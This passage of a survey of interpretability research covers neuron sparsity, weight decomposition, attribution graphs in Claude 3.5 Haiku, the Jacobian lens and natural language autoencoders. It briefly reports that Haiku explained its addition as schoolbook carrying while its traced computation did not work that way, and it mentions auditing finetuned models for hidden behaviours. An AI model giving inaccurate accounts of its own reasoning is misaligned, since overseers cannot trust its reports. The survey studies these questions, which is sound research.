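The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed every model the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each had to keep on each token. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose with model size in every family of ordinary (dense) models.

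| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The companion study had also left untouched a shared expert in each layer that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons in the count, the share of neurons kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 percent, although 12 percent was enough when the team ranked all the active neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. These results qualify the claim about sparsity but do not test whether individual neurons have a single function, which the team plans to examine in a separate labelling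 study.

The choice of texts can also make neurons look simpler. The LessWrong author testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers most need explanations for unusual inputs like these, and a description fitted to ordinary text may fail on them.

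Several critics doubt that readable neurons would change much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the 2023 work on modular addition, finds the research interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

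Hilton's point can hold even if a high share of neurons are readable, because someone could know what every neuron does and still not know how 286,000 of them produce a prediction. Some evidence suggests that small groups of neurons account for much of the prediction in certain cases. In an example from *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), researchers removed all but ten of the MLP neurons in six layers, and the prediction stayed largely the same. Four of the ten were always active. The median KL divergence from the original prediction was 0.053. However, the method left many prompts unexplained.

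Cammarata and the companion study's other authors work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and stands to benefit commercially from good news about the field. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest makes replication by outsiders more important, and outsiders can attempt it because the Qwen models' weights are public.

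### Evidence from other teams

Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a partly similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds "John" for two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. This does not show that each neuron has only one function, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

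Some neurons do seem to respond to several subjects. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, describes one neuron in a 270-million-parameter Gemma model that responds to chemistry, biology and software, and another that responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The second had an automated description score of 0.93, so a high score does not guarantee that a neuron responds to a single subject. Both are illustrative examples from a small model, so they give little idea of how common such neurons are.

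*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives each side some support. Transcoders are similar to SAEs but are trained to imitate an MLP layer. The paper found that many transcoder features match individual neurons, with similar inputs, outputs and activations. The remaining features varied with the training seed, which is a reason to doubt that they are units of the model, but they also represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represented.

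### Whether readable neurons refute superposition

Superposition is different from polysemanticity, because features can overlap in the residual stream even if every neuron responds to only one feature. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons across its 12 layers, and all write to a stream with 768 dimensions. At most 768 of their output vectors can be at right angles to one another, so the rest have to overlap.

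Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes this middle position. She expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, where it is more needed, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Cammarata's results are evidence against arbitrary packing in neurons, but they don't settle whether the residual stream uses compression.

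Compression in the stream makes the weights harder to interpret. If one neuron's output direction overlaps by accident with another's input direction, the weights show a strong connection between them even though the model never uses it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call these interference weights. They study them in a one-layer transformer and point out that they can make a computation hard to interpret even when its features are readable. Anthropic researchers had found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

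### Splitting the weights into components

Neurons exist only in MLPs, and attention layers have no equally obvious small parts. Parameter decomposition applies to both kinds of layer because it divides the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), several of whom also work at Goodfire, introduced the latest version, VPD, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They start from the premise that neurons and attention heads do not always correspond to single computations.

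VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each term, or subcomponent, reads one direction of its input, v_c, and writes along one direction of its output, u_c. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method handle superposition. An additional term holds the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. During training, a function estimates how important each subcomponent is on each input. Training aims to make as few subcomponents as possible important at once, while preserving the model's output when the others are removed.

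How subcomponents are removed matters because their effects can cancel. Suppose two supposedly unimportant subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same activation. Ablating both changes nothing, but ablating either one alone shifts the activation by 5. VPD therefore requires the output to be preserved under every combination of full and partial ablations of the unimportant subcomponents. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training searches for the ones that damage the output most. Earlier versions sampled combinations at random and could miss harmful ones.

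Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders did under standard training, and its parts were about as interpretable, with less feature splitting. Some attention subcomponents spanned several heads, including a pair that detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also hand-edited the weights of the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the model changed as they had predicted.

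VPD requires a separate and demanding training process for every model studied. Each component would take as much memory as the model itself if stored as a full set of weights, so VPD uses simple matrices and groups them afterwards if necessary. The test model is nearly 500 times smaller than Qwen3-32B. According to the discussion in *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, VPD may also be unable to separate circuits in the same layer that are active on every token, because no input activates one without the other.

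### Training a model to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, instead of searching for simple parts in a finished model. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, so a researcher can follow them one by one.

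To test whether this made circuits smaller, they gave the models simple Python tasks and pruned as many parts as they could while keeping performance at a set level. They mean-ablated the pruned parts. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar loss. One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head in a later layer then copies the type to the end of the string.

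Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A circuit in a weight-sparse model also may not explain an ordinary model that does the same task, since a change of architecture can produce a different algorithm, as it did in the modular-addition networks.

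### What the evidence supports

Neurons are the easiest place to start for a researcher with an existing model, since they require no second network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

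The companion study's simulations give good evidence of causal accuracy for strong activations, and VPD's hand edit gives less evidence of it for weights. The neuron account is weakest on coverage, because the 90 percent estimate is preliminary and leaves out attention. Neurons are more stable than learned dictionaries because they do not change when a researcher retrains an interpretability tool, but their descriptions may change with the texts used. The pruned circuits in weight-sparse models are sufficient for their tasks by construction, while the ablations in Qwen3.6 show only that most weak activations are unnecessary for ordinary text. The detection and auditing results are relevant to usefulness, but they do not measure whether neuron descriptions help people predict a model's behaviour.

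## Tracing arithmetic and rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing how features combine to produce an answer, one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The second paper's best-known results concern how Haiku adds two numbers and how it finds a rhyme.

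### From a model to a graph

To follow one feature's influence on another in a later layer, researchers have to get through the MLPs in between, whose nonlinear neurons mix many signals. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a large set of sparse features in place of the neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

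a(n) = JumpReLU(E(n) x(n))

ŷ(n) = D(1→n) a(1) + D(2→n) a(2) + … + D(n→n) a(n)

Here x(n) is the residual stream at layer n, a(n) holds the activities of that layer's features, and ŷ(n) is the prediction of the MLP's output. Training adjusts the encoder E and the decoders D to reduce the prediction error over all layers, with a sparsity penalty. Haiku's largest CLT had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

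Explanations are shorter with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) because its features can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced this chain with features in the first layer.

The researchers then build a replacement model by substituting the CLT for the MLPs. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so for each prompt they add back the difference between the real MLP outputs and the CLT's predictions as fixed error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling in layer normalisation at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence for the explanation.

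Between features, everything that remains is linear. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is therefore a product:

effect of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the sum over all paths from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A target's total input is the sum of these effects. For example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive 2.0 from features for Texas, 1.5 from features for capitals and 0.5 from error terms, so the Texas features would supply half its input.

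These effects are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the nodes and edges that least influence the output. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes", such as three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.

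The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, Haiku, and the researchers test it by changing groups of features in that model. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Haiku therefore uses the intermediate step of identifying the state, although the graph also contains a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

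### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph splits into parallel paths. One path approximates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, and a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

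The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers directly can only add a contribution from each:

f(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + constant

It follows that f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4). If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore, no feature can pick out the sums of 5 in one step. The model must first recognise particular pairs of digits, and later features can combine the pairs that give the same result.

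Because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, the researchers could plot each feature's activity on all of them. They used these plots to correct some of their labels. For example, they had labeled one feature "sum ends in 5" based on ordinary text, but it responded to 6 and 9.

Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change, but not always which digit would replace it.

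The same feature also contributes to sums that are not written out in the text. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995. That year is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's founding, so the final digits being added are 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

When asked how it had reached 95, Haiku answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of that procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add. The graph leaves out part of the computation, so there could still be a carrying step in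 the error terms. But the interventions support the two paths, neither of which carries a 1. Ameisen and colleagues also consider their features compatible with the clock algorithm from modular addition, which other researchers had found signs of in language models.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Given the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, the choice of rhyme began at the newline between the two lines, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

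To test whether the features for "rabbit" and "habit" mattered, the researchers suppressed them and added a feature for "green", found in another poem, at one token at a time. Only the change at the newline affected the prediction of the final word. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so the more informative result is that adding "green" at other tokens had no effect.

Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" features had helped produce "like" by activating features for comparisons. Without them, Haiku used a transition that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" at the newline, and Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70 percent of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it replaced a line about the peaceful night with "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

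The 70 percent figure measures how often Haiku can write towards a word that someone else has supplied, not how often it chooses its own rhymes in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The CLT may have lacked the right features for the others, or Haiku may not always plan.

Haiku's weights and its CLT are private, so outside researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model is planning only if there is evidence that an internal representation causes it both to produce a particular later word and to prepare the context for that word. A probe that can predict the word shows neither effect. They tested Qwen3 models on short prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant"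 comes next. Only the largest model they traced, with 14 billion parameters, usually chose "an" when it should. Setting its features for the planned word to zero made it worse at this, and amplifying such features in prompts that models had got wrong made "an" much more likely. Amplifying random features did not help.

On 985 couplets, the larger Qwen3 models rhymed more than half the time, and they often identified a rhyme in advance. But Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that the rhyme shaped the words leading up to it.

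*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the position test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The intervention again worked at a single position, but this was nearly always the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme. Random features also had their largest effects there, but those effects were much smaller. Changing the newline did not affect the rhyme. When the models had a whole line to write, the added word usually became the first word of the line (in 703 of 720 samples under one condition), and the rhyme did not change.

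Jacopin selected features by the words they promote, which could miss a plan represented in some other way, so he also patched the newline's entire residual stream, at every layer, from a poem with a different rhyme. This moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. He interprets the results as limiting how far the finding generalises, not as refuting it, because Haiku is a far larger model.

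Size may not be the only factor. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), a feature for words that rhyme with "night" in Google's Gemma 2 9B is also active on the newline before the rhyming line, and steering it there can change the rhyme. The corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, is not active on newlines. Planning at the newline is well supported in Haiku and has some support in one open model, but it is not how language models rhyme in general. Anthropic later repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, as the next section describes.

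### How well the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues did much of their evaluation on an 18-layer research model instead of Haiku. Without error terms or frozen attention, the best replacement for this model predicted the same next token as the original in 50 percent of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong, as well as easy ones that it predicted with more than 80 percent confidence. Scores on narrower tasks can be much higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement between Qwen3-0.6B and its replacement model on the paper's own prompts.

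The CLT's reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for the research model and 21.7 percent for Haiku. The researchers used two scores to measure how much this error affects a graph. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that does not come from error terms. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way from the prompt to the output. If error terms supplied 20 percent of the input at each of two successive steps, only 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) of the influence would be traceable from end to end. In one example graph, the CLT had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

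The team also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and compared the changes in later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation averaged 0.72. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds similar graphs for the image generator FLUX.1 schnell, reports comparable agreement on a related test.

A more general check gave less favourable results. The researchers made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they became less similar over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects on nearby layers than on distant ones.

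Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is built into the method. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the MLP outputs in the affected layers at precomputed values, so the feature's direct effect on another feature in those layers follows from the same weights that produced the graph. Effects in later layers and changes in the model's answer are better evidence that the graph is right. The researchers also usually intervened at the layer where the effect was largest, and often had to push features well beyond their normal range.

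Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model does. Error terms sometimes hide nearly all of the computation. In a request for malicious code that contained misspelled words and mixed upper and lower case, almost all the nodes on those words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused.

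### Explaining where attention goes

Because the method takes attention patterns as given, it can miss the most important step. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word, and the same would be true for any induction head.

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention. They describe the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features and multiply out the attention score:

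score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀQᵀK dⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here fᵢ is the activity of a feature at the position that attends, gⱼ is the activity of a feature at the position it attends to, and the d's are the features' directions. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, attention heads at the second "Aunt" matched both names in general and names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the features for aunts' and uncles' names from what these heads could match, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to alter 3 to 10 percent of the heads, perhaps because other heads compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

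The method also showed that when Haiku is asked whether a banana is a given colour, some heads attend to "banana" if the colour fits, and others do so if it does not. When the question was whether a banana is yellow, replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. Unexpectedly, Haiku did not seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the question.

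This extension uses sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of a CLT, so the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear. Positions compete for a head's attention, but the extension does not automatically show why a head ignored the other positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to split attention scores into readable parts. The research group OpenMOSS has built replacement models that substitute for attention as well as MLPs, and the website Neuronpedia can generate their graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

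### One prompt and one substitute

A graph describes a single prompt, and its features may not be active on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The CLT's weights could give a more general account because they are the same for every prompt, but interference weights, which the model never uses, obscure that account. Restricting the analysis to features active on addition problems removed most of the interference weights and gave a readable account of two-digit addition as a whole. The researchers had much less success outside such narrow tasks.

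A more basic objection is that the CLT may compute the right outputs differently from the model. Suppose an early layer of the model detects "Copenhagen" and a later layer uses this to compute "Denmark". A CLT could use one early feature to write both results, with no feature for the second step. This would give the same outputs with a lower sparsity penalty, because fewer features are active. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* reports this problem in a toy model with a known circuit, where CLTs replaced multi-step computations with sums of single-step ones. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, in which CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

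*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that matching outputs cannot rule this out. Anthropic responds by intervening in the original model. The answer "Sacramento" came from Haiku, not from its replacement model, so Haiku must respond to something like a representation of the state. This supports the main steps that the researchers tested, but not the thousands of other edges in a graph.

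### Counting characters in a line

In October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a more detailed study of a single ability, predicting line breaks. Much of the text that models learn from, such as old emails and source code, has lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although it receives only tokens. The researchers wrapped prose passages at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability.

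In the attribution graph, features for the current position in the line combine with features for the width of the previous line to estimate how much room is left. The model then compares this estimate with the length of the next word. Ten features represent the position, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Gurnee and colleagues found that the position can be described more simply as a twisting curve, formed by the average activations for character counts from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variance in these averages, and the ten features correspond to stretches of the curve.

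The comparison with the line width takes place in attention heads. If p(c) is the point on the curve for a count of c characters and q(w) is the point on a similar curve for a line width of w, a head's score behaves roughly like

score = q(w) · R p(c)

where R is a rotation that lines up the two curves at a fixed offset. The score is therefore highest when the number of characters left, w − c, is close to that offset. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate.

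The researchers tested the curve by moving Haiku's activation along it. At the end of a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Making this change in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Removing the curve's dimensions seriously hurt Haiku's predictions only when the next token was a line break. The team also found short strings of characters that divert the attention of the heads involved and disrupt the count.

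Gurnee and colleagues call the many features needed to represent one quantity a "complexity tax" on this kind of explanation. But the features also helped them find the mechanism. They had first tried probing and patching without a graph and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

The curves do not appear in every counting task. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested four other tasks in three open models, including tracking the depth of nested brackets and the size of numbers. They found similar curves when the model could compute the quantity from the tokens themselves, but not when it had to combine information from many positions or interpret meaning. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

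The evidence for causal accuracy is good for the main steps in the Haiku examples and best for line breaks, where researchers could vary the count continuously. Coverage is low because the graphs contain error terms and three-quarters of prompts gave no satisfying result. The addition feature is stable across very different texts, while planning at the newline varies between models. Adding a word at the newline is often enough to change the rhyme, but it is not known whether rhyming requires planned words, since the researchers could not find them in half of the poems. The developers of the graphs used them to discover mechanisms, but none of these studies measured whether the graphs help other people predict or correct a model's behaviour.

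## Putting activations into words in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5

Researchers have to label the features in an attribution graph, but two methods that Anthropic researchers published in 2026 produce words directly from an activation. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a few short paragraphs. The researchers tested the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the NLA mainly on Claude Opus 4.6. The outputs are easy to read, but it is harder to check whether they describe the model accurately.

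### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix U, which normally reads only the last layer, to an earlier one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(U norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream at that layer, and norm is the model's final layer normalisation. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. This works well in late layers. The same matrix often gives meaningless words in earlier layers, because they represent information along different directions from the last layer.

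The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. That training rewards the map for predicting the final output early. If an activation represents "spider" and the model is going to answer "eight", a map that outputs "eight" scores well but hides the intermediate step "spider".

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is based on cause and effect. It measures how a slight change in h at position t would change the final residual stream at that position and every later one:

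J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts and positions with t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Jh))

The derivative is a matrix of rates of change, called a Jacobian. On a single prompt, it mixes a concept's general effect with how the model uses the concept in that prompt. Averaging over a thousand prompts leaves mostly the general effect, which is an activation's tendency to make the model produce a given word, now or later. If J is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

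*J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens first gives continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, then shifts to "legs" and "claws". In roughly the first third of a model's layers, though, the Jacobian lens also gives mostly noise.

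### Testing for a shared workspace

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues claim that these directions approximate a workspace, a small set of representations that many parts of the model write to and read from when the model reasons in steps. The name comes from a theory of human consciousness, but the experiments test only how these representations function in the model.

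The main experiment swaps two concepts. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant":

c = V⁺h  h_new = h + V(swapped c − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the activation's coordinates along the two directions. If these are 4 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap makes them 0.5 and 4 and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to both directions unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which names neither animal, the swap changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated middle step for a random alternative produced the answer matching that alternative in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on Haiku 4.5.

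Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that Sonnet uses the animal before it has computed the answer. If the direction for "spider" worked only because it overlaps with the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another control tests whether the lens directions matter more than other representations of the same concept. The researchers built a vector for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations on suitable prompts, and split it into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. They swapped each part while the model named an item it had been told to think of, such as a sport, and while it answered two-step questions.

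| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | New answer ranked first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector made of lens directions | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The remainder accounts for about 93 percent of a concept vector's variance in the first task and 85 to 90 percent in the second, yet it has much less effect. Most of that effect disappears when the researchers stop the remainder from changing the lens coordinates in later layers. This is stronger evidence than the swaps alone because it compares two representations of the same concept.

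A shared workspace should also let different operations use the same representation. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer only 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled their strength. The swaps failed mostly when the original concept had been weak in the lens, as number words were.

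### What the workspace leaves out

Some tasks use the same information without going through these directions. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

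The same division appeared in the line-break task of the previous section. While Sonnet wrapped text at a fixed width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When Sonnet was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

To test the workspace as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words that the model was already likely to produce next, so that the test would affect reasoning more than output. At the heaviest of three settings, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sonnet kept nearly all its ability to classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. It did worse than unmodified Haiku 4.5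 at translation, summaries and analogies. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less when it could write out its working, as one would expect if the removed directions normally hold intermediate results.

About 25 of these directions are active at once in the middle layers, and together they explain less than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues have no rule for predicting which tasks will need these directions, so "automatic" partly means whatever the model can still do after the directions are ablated. They warn that a misaligned behaviour that has become automatic might not appear in the lens.

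The lens can name only single-token concepts. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a document, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. A list such as "spider", "legs", "eight" also does not show how the concepts are related. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the single-token limit by proposing whole phrases, deriving a direction for each from its text, and comparing that direction with the activation.

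### Outside comment on the workspace

Anthropic invited responses to the study, which appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, see close functional parallels with the brain. They also point out that the brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. After they asked for evidence that concepts enter the workspace all at once, Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment that blended the embeddings of two countries. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while layers from about 38 percent of the model's depth onward settled on one country or the other.

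Neel Nanda, another commentator, worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to try to repeat several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens built from only 25 prompts. The experiments on concepts shared between languages worked, and naming an item had a weak positive effect. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda says may be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, a result that the control on Sonnet was meant to rule out. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related directions.

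He is nevertheless convinced that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it, though he is less sure of the detailed claims about its structure. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The replication is evidence that the method works on a second model family, but it does not yet support the claim that intermediate steps generally pass through these directions.

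### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA can describe ideas that take a sentence to express. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the squared error:

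loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

This loss does not require readable English, and in early experiments some verbalizers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's output close to this style. The summaries make the descriptions legible but introduce another model's assumptions about what an activation contains. The researchers acknowledge this bias but did not study it closely.

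They measure reconstruction by the share of variance explained:

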